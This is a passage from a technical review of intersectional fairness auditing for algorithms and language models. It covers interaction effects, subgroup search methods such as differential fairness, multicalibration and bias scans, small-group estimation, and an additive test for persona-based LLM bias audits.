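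Changing the scale does not remove the interaction for Face++. Its error rate was much higher for darker-skinned than for lighter-skinned women, but almost the same for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men. No change of scale can make a large effect equal to one close to zero. Lender A's interaction is just as robust, because its gender gaps are in opposite directions.

Percentage points are usually the better scale for deciding whom to help, because they show how many people would benefit. In the tutorial's example, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. A hundred doses would cure three more people in the first group or five more in the second, even though the cure rate rises by a larger ratio in the first (2.5 versus 2.25). Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that, after a long debate, recent work in epidemiology favours the additive scale. Log-odds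 may be more informative for an auditor who wants to know what a logistic model has learned.

Even when an interaction is reported in percentages, its size depends on whether the separate effects were added in log-odds or in probabilities. For logistic models of health outcomes, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, take the predicted probability for a combined group and subtract the probability that the separate effects alone would give. For the lender that cuts odds to a third, the result is 10% minus 10%, or zero, because the effects were added in log-odds. Kanubala and Valera's contrast gives plus 10 percentage points for the same lender.

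This difference affects their experiment because they define interaction on approval rates but add the bias before the simulation turns scores into decisions. Their general formula puts the coefficients inside a function such as a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. The simulation uses a threshold instead, but applicants' scores vary at random, so the approval rate also follows a curve rather than a straight line.

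With a sigmoid and a starting approval rate of 50%, coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90 would raise approval to 70% and 71% separately and to 85% together, while adding the two separate increases gives 91%. The contrast is minus 6 points, even though the interaction coefficient is zero. With the same coefficients and a starting rate of 20%, it would be plus 4 points. The data meant to show multiple discrimination could therefore contain an interaction by Kanubala and Valera's own definition.

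A larger problem is that the intersectional data don't fit the definition, which requires both marginal gaps to be zero. If a coefficient changes the approval rate only for Black women and leaves the other three groups equal, each marginal gap is half the contrast. On the same sigmoid, the coefficient of 2.00 would produce a contrast of 38 points and marginal gaps of 19 points each, so these data are compounded. A test of the definition would need a pattern like Lender A's.

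### Whether a harm must be non-additive to be intersectional

Kanubala and Valera assume that intersectional discrimination is non-additive by definition. In *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality*, the political scientists Block, Golder and Golder (2023) defend a similar view, which they put as "no interaction effect, no intersectionality". They hold that intersectionality means categories such as race and gender are inseparable, and that data can refute this claim in a particular setting. If race and gender each affect an outcome separately, the claim is false for that outcome.

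This standard requires an auditor to compare all four groups, including white men. A gap between Black women and white women shows that race matters among women, but it would also appear if the effects of race and gender added up. In the headscarf example, an auditor would need to know how employers treat women with German names who wear headscarves. Block and colleagues also don't think an interaction is enough to confirm a theory. They count fifteen ways two categories with two values each can combine to affect an outcome, so a researcher has to predict which pattern will appear.

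In *Understanding unequal ageing*, Evans and colleagues also argue that a missing interaction does not refute intersectionality, because what people experience is distinct from the effect it has on a particular outcome. Black women might face a kind of discrimination that nobody else does and still have the rate of diabetes that the separate effects of race and gender predict. They consider the total inequality the main point of the analysis. In their simulated example of diabetes in 384 combined groups, separate effects account for more than 90% of the variation between groups, but the predicted share of people with diabetes still ranges from 4.9% to 40.5%.

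Much of this disagreement is about what the word should mean. In AI, most work is closer to the additive view, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025). Whichever definition auditors prefer, they have practical reasons to report both the contrast and the gap. Reporting only the contrast would give the multiple-discrimination lender a score of zero, although Black women are 20 points behind white men. Reporting only the gap could leave Black women without a legal remedy. Kanubala and Valera point out that people can bring separate complaints about race and sex when the effects are separable, but many legal systems do not recognise a harm that exists only in combination.

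### Kong's objection to splitting groups

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Kong (2022) objects to treating fairness as equal statistics across combined groups. Kong first argues that this approach studies intersecting attributes, such as race and gender, when intersectionality is mainly about intersecting systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism. Face recognition makes more errors on Black women partly because its training data contain few pictures of them. Kong traces this shortage to the people who collect and use the pictures. Poorly paid crowdworkers may unconsciously treat white or male faces as typical, and engineering teams with few Black women may not notice the omission. Equalising the error rates would not change these conditions.

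The second complaint is that auditors have no good way to decide when to stop dividing people into smaller groups. Kong imagines a hiring model that favours Asian men who hold work visas and attended East Coast universities over Asian men who are US citizens and attended West Coast ones. It is unclear whether the citizens need protection or the difference is a coincidence. Splitting people by 30 binary attributes would produce more than a billion groups, most of them with few members or none. But if researchers keep only the groups large enough to analyse, they may leave out people who are rare in the data because of oppression. Kong calls this arbitrary selection another form of fairness gerrymandering.

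Some groups are missing from the data. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans person, on airport body scanners. The operator has to select "male" or "female", and either choice can trigger an alarm because the scanner compares the passenger with a standard male or female body. An auditor cannot compare the false-alarm rate for nonbinary people with the rates for other groups if the system has no category for them.

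Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the shortage of Black women in the field. Kong argues that fairness might require a higher admission rate for Black women. Some harms don't involve rates, such as when a search for "black girls" returns mostly pornography.

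One way to avoid endless splitting is to use only the attributes that the law protects. Kong objects that this would exclude people whom the law has not yet recognised, and notes that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively recent. Evans and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule, which is to choose attributes by asking which forms of marginalisation matter for the population and the outcome, and to treat the resulting labels as provisional. This fits Kong's emphasis on oppression and gives a reason to include race before university location, though people will still disagree about difficult cases.

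Small groups pose a partly separate problem. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats it as an estimation problem, in which limited data make it hard to verify that a model is fair. An auditor who cannot measure precisely how a model treats a small group can report that without concluding that the group does not matter.

Foulds and colleagues partly answer the complaint about oppression. They base their metric on a framework that analyses how interlocking systems of power affect people, so researchers can use equal rates as a standard without ignoring those systems. But the calculation uses only each group's outcomes, so it would give the same score whatever caused them.

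Researchers might also reply that ending oppression is outside the scope of computer science. Kong agrees that it is not their responsibility alone and recommends working with affected communities and other disciplines. Kong accepts that equalising outcomes across combined groups is a step forward, but calls it "weak" fairness, reserving "strong" fairness for using algorithms to challenge oppression. Kong's objection is therefore more persuasive against treating equal rates as the final goal than against measuring them. Kong's own argument begins with the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured for Black women.

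The objection applies to interactions as much as to gaps. Kanubala and Valera describe non-additive discrimination as "structural", but their contrast uses the same four approval rates as the other metrics, so it adds no information about causes. When being a woman and being Black each cut the odds of approval to a third, the contrast was plus 10 points only because it was calculated from approval rates rather than odds. They recommend causal methods that would separate direct, indirect and interaction effects, which could at least show whether a gap arises in the lending decision or earlier, in education or income.

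## Searching many subgroups and estimating small ones

An auditor with two binary attributes can compare all four combined groups. With ten or twenty attributes, there are thousands of groups, and nobody can say in advance which ones a model treats badly, so the auditor has to search for them. Combining more attributes also makes the groups smaller, and an extreme result for a group of six people may be due to chance.

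### Turning the audit into a prediction problem

No auditor can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They therefore search only groups defined by a simple rule on the sensitive attributes. The rule might be a conjunction, such as "Black and female", or a linear threshold, which gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weighted total exceeds a cutoff.

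The audit multiplies two numbers for each group: α, the group's share of the population, and β, the difference between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. The model passes if α × β is at most γ, a tolerance set in advance, for every group searched. An auditor can check false positive rates the same way by looking only at people whose true outcome is negative.

The product α × β is the number of approvals a group has above or below what the overall rate would give it, divided by the whole population. The earlier lender approved 2 of 20 Black women, eight fewer than the overall rate would give. With 900 applicants in all, their score is 8/900, or about 0.009. White women received eight more approvals than the overall rate would give, so they have the same score, although their approval rate is 52% and that of Black women is 10%.

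An auditor can find the group with the highest score by looking for the rule that best guesses each decision from the sensitive attributes alone. Lender A approved 60% of white men and Black women and 40% of everyone else. If the auditor guesses "approved" for Black women and "refused" for all others, the guess is right for 60 of the 100 Black women and 160 of the other 300 applicants, or 55% of the time. The score for Black women is their share of applicants (0.25) times the gap between their approval rate and the overall rate (0.10), or 0.025. When the overall approval rate is 50%, as it is here, the accuracy of such a guess is 50% plus twice the score. (For a group with a below-average rate, the auditor reverses the guess.) The most accurate rule of this kind therefore picks out the group with the highest score.

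Computer scientists call this kind of task weak agnostic learning. The learner must predict better than chance whenever some rule in the permitted class does. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means that a small advantage over chance is enough. Kearns and colleagues prove that a method for auditing yields a method for weak agnostic learning, and vice versa, with some loss in the size of the violation that an audit is sure to find. Earlier researchers had shown that weak agnostic learning is hard even for conjunctions, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can solve the auditing problem on all possible data in polynomial time.

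This worst-case result matters little when there are few attributes. *Intersectional Fairness* describes a quick way to check every group by counting people and approvals once for the finest groups, then adding up those counts for the coarser ones. If each two-valued attribute can take either value or be left open, ten attributes give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, groups, which a computer can easily check, but twenty give 3.5 billion. For larger searches, Kearns and colleagues use ordinary learning methods such as regression, which often work well on real data despite the worst-case result. However, an unfair group may still exist when such a method finds none.

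### A game between Learner and Auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train fairer models, through a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of prediction error and fairness penalties. The Auditor then finds the group with the largest violation under the mix of classifiers chosen so far, and adds a penalty for that group if the violation exceeds γ. The final model picks one of the Learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

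One version of the game provably gets close to the most accurate fair mix in a polynomial number of steps if both players can solve their own tasks perfectly. Kearns and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiment, which is only guaranteed to get close eventually. They used 122 features to predict which of 1,994 US communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Auditor searched over 18 attributes related to race, such as each racial group's share of residents and average income.

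A model that always predicted low crime would have 30% error. The game produced a range of models, from one with 12% error and a violation of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no violation. A violation of 0.025 isn't trivial, because it could mean that the false positive rate was 25 percentage points from the average in a set of low-crime communities making up 10% of the data. The "no violation" result is less certain because the Auditor relied on regression to find groups and the researchers measured fairness on the training data.

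Evidence is mixed on how often methods that satisfy fairness constraints for each attribute separately violate them for combined groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up by Kearns's group as showing that common fairness methods frequently do so, and substantially. Molina and Loiseau draw a weaker conclusion from the same follow-up, reporting that separate and joint unfairness were unrelated for some datasets and classifiers, correlated for others, and sometimes equal.

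### Differential fairness and multicalibration

Foulds and colleagues wanted a measure that protects small groups as much as large ones. Their *differential fairness* compares every pair of combined groups, *s* and *s*′, on the probability of every outcome *y*:

*e*<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ P(*y* | *s*) / P(*y* | *s*′) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup>

The model's score is the smallest ε that satisfies this for all pairs and outcomes. It equals the largest difference in log probability between any two groups, so a score of zero means that every group has the same outcome probabilities. The measure extends the four-fifths guideline to a sliding scale, on which the guideline corresponds to an ε of 0.22 for approvals.

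The lender in the opening section approved 80% of white men and 30% of Black women. The ratio of approval rates is 2.7, and the ratio of refusal rates is 70/20, or 3.5. ε is the logarithm of the larger ratio, which is 1.25. The table compares ε with the size-weighted gap for three lenders, counting only groups defined by both race and gender.

| | Largest size-weighted gap | Differential fairness ε |
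|---|---|---|
| Opening section's lender | 0.075 | 1.25 |
| Lender A | 0.025 | 0.41 |
| Lender that approved 2 of 20 Black women | 0.009 | 1.79 |

The last lender looks best on the first measure and worst on the second. Foulds (2019) makes this contrast in a talk and says that the size-weighted approach "punts on small groups" to prove that its results generalise. Neither measure shows whether a gap comes from an interaction.

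*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extended differential fairness to true and false positive rates and also applied it to data without a model. In a 1994 US census dataset, 30% of white men had high incomes, compared with 6% of Black women. That fivefold ratio alone means ε is at least 1.61, and a model that predicted these incomes perfectly would have the same ε.

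*Multicalibration* suits models that give probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it scores at 70% repay. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every group in a large collection. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of repaying to 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and gender. If 60 of the white men, 60 of the Black women and 40 in each of the other two groups repay, the score is right for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants overall. But it is 10 points off for every combination of race and gender, so the model is not multicalibrated. Scoring white men and Black women at 60% and the other two groups at 40% would fix this.

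*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated model only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The guarantee again doesn't cover small groups. Multicalibration also doesn't require equal approval rates. If one group repays less often, an accurate score will reflect that, whatever the reason.

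### The Conditional Bias Scan

A search over thousands of groups will always find one that looks worst. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) introduced Bias Scan, which searches for the subgroup whose risk a model most significantly over- or underestimates. Kearns and colleagues objected that searching all possible subgroups risks mistaking noise for bias. Bias Scan also compares predictions only with outcomes and does not compare groups with each other.

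The Conditional Bias Scan, which Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) presented in a preprint of *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, addresses both problems. The auditor names one protected class, such as Black defendants. The algorithm then searches for the part of that class that fares worst relative to its counterpart outside the class, comparing Black women with non-Black women, for instance. It has four steps:

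1. The auditor chooses a standard. *Separation* compares predictions among people with the same actual outcome, as equalized odds does. *Sufficiency* compares outcomes among people with the same prediction, as calibration does.
2. The algorithm estimates what the prediction or outcome would be for each member of the class if membership made no difference. To do this, it fits a model to people outside the class, giving more weight to those whose other features resemble the members'.
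3. It searches for the subgroup whose actual figures depart most from these estimates. Starting from a random subgroup, it takes one feature at a time and chooses the set of values that raises the score most. A feature with ten values has 1,023 possible sets, but a mathematical property of the score means the algorithm has to check only ten of them. It repeats this until nothing improves, then starts again elsewhere in case it was stuck.
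4. A permutation test compares the winning score with the best scores that the search finds when there is no bias. Because those searches are just as thorough, the comparison allows for the number of groups examined.

Boxer and colleagues tested the scan on 100 datasets that combined real defendants' features with invented outcomes and predictions. In each, they added bias against a randomly chosen part of a protected class. They then compared the group each method found with the group they had biased the data against, dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in either. All four versions of the scan beat Kearns and colleagues' software, GerryFair, and another method, Multiaccuracy Boost. The scan's advantage was in finding small groups. When the bias affected the whole protected class, Multiaccuracy Boost did about as well as the scan, and so did GerryFair if the bias was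 in the predictions.

The test suits the scan rather well because the added bias was a constant shift in log-odds for a group defined by lists of feature values, which is the pattern the scan looks for. GerryFair searches with linear rules instead. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that real bias may take other forms. They also found that the separation scans flagged a subgroup with a higher true rate of the outcome even when the model's probabilities were accurate. An auditor who uses separation therefore has to decide whether such a difference counts as bias.

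COMPAS is a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 44% of Black men as high risk, compared with 19% of non-Black men. The scan identified Black men as the group with the most significant disparity, but this adds little to an audit by race alone, which would have found rates of 42% and 20%. The significance test shows only that a disparity as strong as the one among Black men is unlikely to be chance, not that the gap is larger among men than among women.

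The result for age is better evidence that searching many subgroups is useful. COMPAS scores were well calibrated for older and younger defendants overall. But among men with five or fewer prior offences, those aged 25 or over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores. Prior offences are not a sensitive attribute, so an audit restricted to race, sex and age would not have isolated this group.

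In the journal version, Boxer and colleagues (2026) also report statistically significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Combining attributes in a dataset this small soon produces groups with very few people.

### Groups too small to measure

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich and colleagues count the groups that a European audit might have to cover. Three binary attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities give 2,592 combined groups (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12). This count leaves out age, and ethnicity and nationality both have more values than it includes.

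Suppose an auditor has four people from each of these groups, 10,368 in all, and the model approves everyone with the same 50% probability. The chance that all four members of a group are refused is 1 in 16, so the auditor should expect about 162 groups with no approvals and another 162 with no refusals. Without some correction, differential fairness would be infinite for a model with no bias. *Intersectional Fairness* shows that each extra two-valued attribute doubles the variance of the estimated rates, because it halves the groups. The paper proposes comparing the spread between groups with the spread that chance alone would produce.

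Kearns and colleagues avoid the problem by giving small groups less weight, which they say is necessary for reliable estimates. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this sets a lower standard of fairness for small groups, which often include people who have historically faced discrimination. A group that is ten times smaller can have a gap ten times larger and still pass. If the tolerance is 0.01, a model can pass while being wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and right about everyone else.

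Their second objection is that weighting by size rewards collecting less data on a group. A group whose accuracy is 70 points below average scores 0.007 if it makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20% (the paper misprints the second figure as 0.014). A company that collected more data on this group could therefore turn a pass into a failure without changing the model.

The first objection is hard to answer because the statistical argument for the weights concerns the number of people in a group, while the weights depend on the group's share of the dataset. In a dataset of ten million people, a group of 1% has 100,000 members, enough for an auditor to measure its approval rate very precisely. There is still a case for using the size-weighted gap to measure how many decisions a bias affects, but it shouldn't be the only test a model has to pass.

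Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether the model performs well enough for every group, and stating how sure the auditor is. If *m* is the accuracy for a group of *n* people, they calculate the range

*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

For a group of 20 people with 70% measured accuracy, the plausible range for accuracy is 53% to 87%. An "optimist" presumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and so accepts that accuracy for this group may be as high as 87%. A "pessimist" presumes the model is unfair until the data show otherwise, and so accepts only 53%. Under either approach, the model's overall score is the lowest accepted accuracy for any group.

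Himmelreich and colleagues admit that the optimist's version can also discourage data collection, because scarce data make it hard to prove unfairness. In their experiments on benchmark datasets, both scores nonetheless tended to rise as they added data. The formula fails for the smallest groups. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, the calculated margin of error is zero, so even the pessimist would accept an accuracy of 100%. On German Credit, the group that determined the score had only one or two members.

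These ranges also need to be wider when there are thousands of groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) treats the audit as many hypothesis tests at once. According to Himmelreich and colleagues, Cherian and Candès repeatedly resample the data to get performance bounds that hold for many groups simultaneously.

### Why interactions need four times the data

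Testing for an interaction takes more data than finding a gap. Suppose an auditor has *N* people divided equally among the four combinations of race and gender, and outcomes have variance σ² within each group. Each group has *N*/4 people, so its average outcome has variance 4σ²/*N*.

The marginal gender gap compares *N*/2 women with *N*/2 men. Each of those averages has variance 2σ²/*N*, and the variances of independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other:

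Var(marginal gap) = 2σ²/*N* + 2σ²/*N* = 4σ²/*N*

The interaction contrast adds and subtracts all four group averages, so all four variances add up:

Var(interaction) = 4 × 4σ²/*N* = 16σ²/*N*

The estimated interaction has four times the variance of the estimated marginal gap, so its standard error is twice as large. Because variance is inversely proportional to *N*, an auditor needs four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as a marginal gap. The estimated gap between two combined groups, such as Black women and white men, has a variance of 8σ²/*N*, which is between the other two. An auditor can therefore establish that Black women fare worse than white men with half the data needed to detect an interaction of the same size.

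In the opening section's lender example, the gender gap and the interaction are both 20 points. With 400 applicants, the gap is about 4.4 standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence, but the interaction is only 2.2 standard errors from zero and barely passes the usual significance test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect when approval rates are near 50%, an auditor would need about 200 people for a marginal gap and 800 for an interaction. If the interaction were half the size of the gap, detecting it would take 16 times as many people as detecting the gap.

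Unequal groups make this worse. The variance of the contrast is σ² times the sum of 1/*n* over the four groups, so the smallest group contributes the most. With 400 white men, 400 white women, 80 Black men and 20 Black women, the variance is almost four times what it would be if the 900 people were divided equally among the groups. The 20 Black women account for about three-quarters of it. Adding 20 more Black women would cut the variance by more than a third, while doubling the number of white applicants would barely reduce it.

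### Borrowing information from larger groups

When statisticians can't get more data, they often use *shrinkage*, which moves a small group's estimate towards a value based on more data or on prior assumptions. The simplest form adds a few imaginary people to every group. With one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, a group with no approvals among 3 applicants gets an estimated approval rate of 1/5, or 20%, while a group with none among 300 gets 1/302, or 0.3%. Foulds and colleagues smooth differential fairness this way so that a single zero count doesn't make the score infinite.

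Smoothing can also hide the worst-treated group. Molina and Loiseau point out that smoothing gives a group with no data an equal probability for every outcome, 50% for a yes/no decision, so the group never counts as the best- or worst-treated. In their tests with eight attributes and 2,000 people, the smoothed score depended mostly on the number of imaginary people added and hardly changed with the true unfairness.

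Morina and colleagues add a margin of error by *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating the score on many random resamples of the data. This doesn't help when a group has no approvals, because it has none in any resample either. They also consider Bayesian estimates, which give a range of plausible values. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) uses hierarchical models, which estimate all the groups together. Morina and colleagues say this approach gives more stable estimates but needs careful tuning and more computing.

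Health researchers use a hierarchical model called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), which Evans and colleagues' tutorial explains. The analyst first fits a model that treats each person's outcome as the sum of an overall average, a departure for their combined group, and individual variation. This model shows how much of the total variation lies between groups. A second model adds the separate effects of race, gender and the other attributes, so each group's remaining departure is its interaction. The drop in between-group variance from the first model to the second measures how much of the inequality is additive.

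Both models assume that the groups' departures come from a bell curve centred on zero, and they estimate its width from all the groups together. The second model therefore pulls each group towards its additive prediction. In the simplest case, a group of *n* people keeps this fraction of its observed departure:

*n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = variance within groups / variance of the departures

Suppose the outcome is a yes/no decision with a variance of 0.25, and the interactions are typically about 5 percentage points, a variance of 0.0025. Then *k* is 100. If the approval rate for a group of 20 is 40 points below its additive prediction, the estimated interaction is a sixth of that gap, or about minus 7 points. For a group of 400 with the same rate, it would be four-fifths of the gap, or minus 32 points. Models for yes/no outcomes usually work in log-odds, which makes the formula more complicated,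 but the same principle applies.

Shrinkage makes sense when an auditor has hundreds of groups to estimate. Most of the extreme figures for tiny groups are noise, and the adjusted estimates are closer to the truth on average across all groups. But an auditor may be looking for the one exception. If a model discriminates severely against a single small group and treats the rest additively, the estimated width of the bell curve will be small and MAIHDA will shrink the exception heavily. A small interaction in a MAIHDA report can therefore mean either that the group follows the additive pattern or that it had too few members to show otherwise. The raw counts and the margin of error help to tell these apart. An auditor can shrink average explanation scores for small groups in the same way, with the same risk. MAIHDA can also report interactions that don't exist, and the next section gives its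 false-positive rate in a 2026 benchmark.

### Inferring joint unfairness from separate attributes

Auditors can also avoid measuring small groups directly. Molina and Loiseau study how much an auditor can learn about combined groups from statistics on single attributes, which usually have plenty of data. Besides the exact result described earlier, they offer an approximation and a bound. The approximation multiplies the largest ratios for the separate attributes as if the exact result's independence conditions held, and the bound allows for departures from those conditions.

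The approximation works well for the opening section's lender, which refused 50% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of 1.67, and 55% of Black applicants and 25% of white applicants, a ratio of 2.2. Multiplying these ratios gives an estimate of 3.7 for the largest ratio between combined groups, close to the true ratio of 3.5. The approximation fails for Lender A. Both marginal ratios are 1, so it predicts no unfairness, but the true ratio is 1.5. An auditor who used it to look for fairness gerrymandering would miss the clearest cases.

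The bound holds for Lender A but is too loose to be very useful. Molina and Loiseau consider two people drawn at random from those who received the same decision, and compare how often each person's combined group receives it. They call a model "probably" fair at a given level if the ratio exceeds that level for few such pairs. Their bound adds an allowance for how far the attributes are from independence, both in the population and among people with the same decision. For Lender A, it guarantees a ratio of at most 5.9 for 90% of pairs, but no pair has a ratio above 1.5. Himmelreich and colleagues also object to the word "probably", because it lets a model pass while a small number of people face severe discrimination.

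Molina and Loiseau tested both tools on a model that predicted poverty from 1990 US census records. The full data cover almost 2.5 million people, enough to calculate the true joint unfairness for selected sets of eight attributes. The approximation was reasonably close on average, but the bounds, which they call "not very effective", were loose. In their artificial data with ten attributes, the marginal gaps nearly cancelled out and the approximation was close to zero, so they left it out of their graphs.

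Their most practical suggestion is an algorithm that combines attributes when there is enough data. It starts with every attribute separate, then merges two of them, such as race and gender, into one attribute with a value for each combination. It makes a merger only if every resulting group has enough people with each decision, and among the possible mergers it picks the one that brings the attributes closest to independence. It repeats this until no more mergers are possible. With 100 applicants in each group, it would merge race and gender for Lender A and measure the ratio of 1.5 directly. With little data, it keeps the attributes separate, and any gaps that cancel out between unmerged attributes stay hidden.

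## Testing each combination against an additive prediction

Many audits of language models look for interactions without calculating an additive prediction. Rahul and colleagues show that the rule these audits use flags groups with no interaction, and they propose a replacement. They test both on artificial data and on the answers of 13 open language models.

### Why the common rule fails

The auditor asks a language model to rate invented people, called personas, on traits such as anxiety and extraversion. A group's profile is its average rating on each trait, and its distance is the straight-line distance from that profile to the average profile of all personas. The *excess* is the combined group's distance minus the larger of the distances for the two groups defined by a single attribute. Under the common rule, the auditor counts any positive excess as a case of intersectional bias.

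In an example from Rahul and colleagues, one attribute shifts the ratings by 3 points and another shifts them by 4 points at a right angle, as would happen if the first affected only anxiety and the second only extraversion. If the effects add, personas with both attributes are 3 points from average on one trait and 4 points on the other, which puts them 5 points away overall. The rule flags them because 5 is more than 4, even though the attributes don't interact.

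The rule also fails when there is only one outcome. The multiple-discrimination lender described earlier approved women and Black applicants each 5 points less often than average, and Black women 10 points less often. That is exactly the sum of the two effects, but the rule would still flag Black women.

Proposition 3.1 of the paper states when this happens. Let *u* and *v* be the shifts for the two attributes, with *u* at least as long as *v*. If the effects add, the combined group shifts by *u* + *v*, and the excess is positive when ‖*u* + *v*‖ is greater than ‖*u*‖. Squaring both lengths and subtracting gives

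‖*u* + *v*‖² − ‖*u*‖² = ‖*v*‖² + 2⟨*u*, *v*⟩

where ⟨*u*, *v*⟩ is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. So with no interaction, the excess is positive exactly when

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ > −½ min(‖*u*‖², ‖*v*‖²)

For shifts of equal length, this covers every angle up to a limit of 120 degrees. For shifts of 3 and 4 points, the limit is about 112 degrees. The rule therefore flags additive groups when the angle between the two shifts is below this limit. Above it, the shifts cancel enough to make the excess negative, and the rule can miss a group that has an interaction.

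A published audit shows how much the missing prediction matters. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to explain science and maths problems to students with different invented backgrounds. They measured the school grade level of the explanations and concluded that bias compounds "non-additively". According to Rahul and colleagues, the audit used a variant of the common rule that measures distance from the most privileged group.

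We can calculate an additive prediction from the averages that Gupta and colleagues report for one model, GPT-4o-mini. Its explanations averaged grade 11.33 for high-income students without a disability, 10.70 for high-income students with one, and 10.65 for low-income students without one. Subtracting both differences from 11.33 gives a prediction of 10.02 for low-income students with a disability. The actual average is 9.87, so the interaction is −0.15. The reported standard deviations and group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.17, so the interaction could easily be due to chance. The separate effects of income and disability add up to about nine-tenths of the 1.46-grade gap between high-income students without a disability and low-income students with one.

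For income and type of college, the combined disadvantage is slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Starting from high-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology, the additive prediction for low-income students at state government colleges is 9.96, and the actual figure is 10.11. Caste and disability are a better candidate for an interaction. Disability lowered the grade level by 1.06 for students from Scheduled Tribes and by 0.54 for students from Scheduled Castes. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, but it is the largest of six comparisons between castes.

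The audit's headline figure is a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but not of an interaction, because the gap between the extremes grows with each attribute included, even when the effects are purely additive.

### Measuring distance from the prediction

The replacement test, ADDIS (Additive Intersectional Screen), begins with a regression that predicts each persona's profile as the overall average plus one shift for each of the persona's attributes. The regression includes every attribute, not just the two under test. Otherwise, if one combined group happened to contain more poor personas than usual, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction.

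The *residual* is a persona's actual profile minus its predicted profile. For each combined group, ADDIS averages the residuals and takes the length of the result, which is the *additive residual distance*, or ARD:

ARD = ‖average of (actual profile − predicted profile)‖

In the example with shifts of 3 and 4 points, the predicted position is (3, 4). A group at that position has an excess of 1 and an ARD of 0. A group at (3, −2) is 6 points from its predicted position but only 3.6 points from the population average, so the common rule does not flag it because its excess is negative.

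ARD is a length and can't be negative, so random noise alone gives every group a positive ARD, and small groups tend to have larger ones. The auditor therefore needs to know how large the ARDs would be without any interaction. Shuffling identities among the personas at random, a common approach, removes the separate effects of race, gender and other attributes as well as any interaction. A group can then look unusual just because one of its attributes matters.

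ADDIS instead uses a method based on work by the statisticians Freedman and Lane, which removes only the interaction:

1. For each persona, the software keeps the predicted profile, reverses the sign of the whole residual with a probability of one half, and adds the two back together.
2. It refits the regression to this artificial dataset and recalculates the ARD of every combined group. It does this for 2,000 artificial datasets.
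3. It standardizes each group's ARD by subtracting that group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken over the real and artificial values. This puts large and small groups on the same scale, called *z*.
4. It records the largest *z* in each artificial dataset. A real group counts as significant only if its *z* exceeds 95% of these maxima.

Suppose 100 personas in a group all score exactly 2 points above their predictions. After the random reversals, about half are 2 points above and half are 2 points below, so the average residual is usually within 0.4 points of zero. The reversals don't change the separate effects, because those are part of the predictions.

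The last step, the max-*z* rule, controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding among all the groups tested. This rate should be at most 5% if the personas' residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

### The benchmark

Nobody knows which groups interact in a language model's real answers, so Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets with known interactions. They started from the real answers of three models and rebuilt each persona's ratings from group averages, adding the leftover variation with a random sign. This kept the separate effects and removed every interaction. They then added interactions by shifting the ratings of every persona in chosen groups by a known amount.

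The first two columns of results below are for datasets with no interactions. The last two are for planted interactions.

| Score and comparison data | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, shuffled identities | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Excess, reversed residuals | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| ARD, reversed residuals (ADDIS) | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

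The common rule falsely flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 groups. Reversing residuals instead of shuffling identities almost eliminated these false flags, but the rule then found only 32% of the planted interactions, compared with 84% for ADDIS. ADDIS had an error rate of 8.7%, above the intended 5%, though the rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0% in a larger calibration with 500 datasets per setting.

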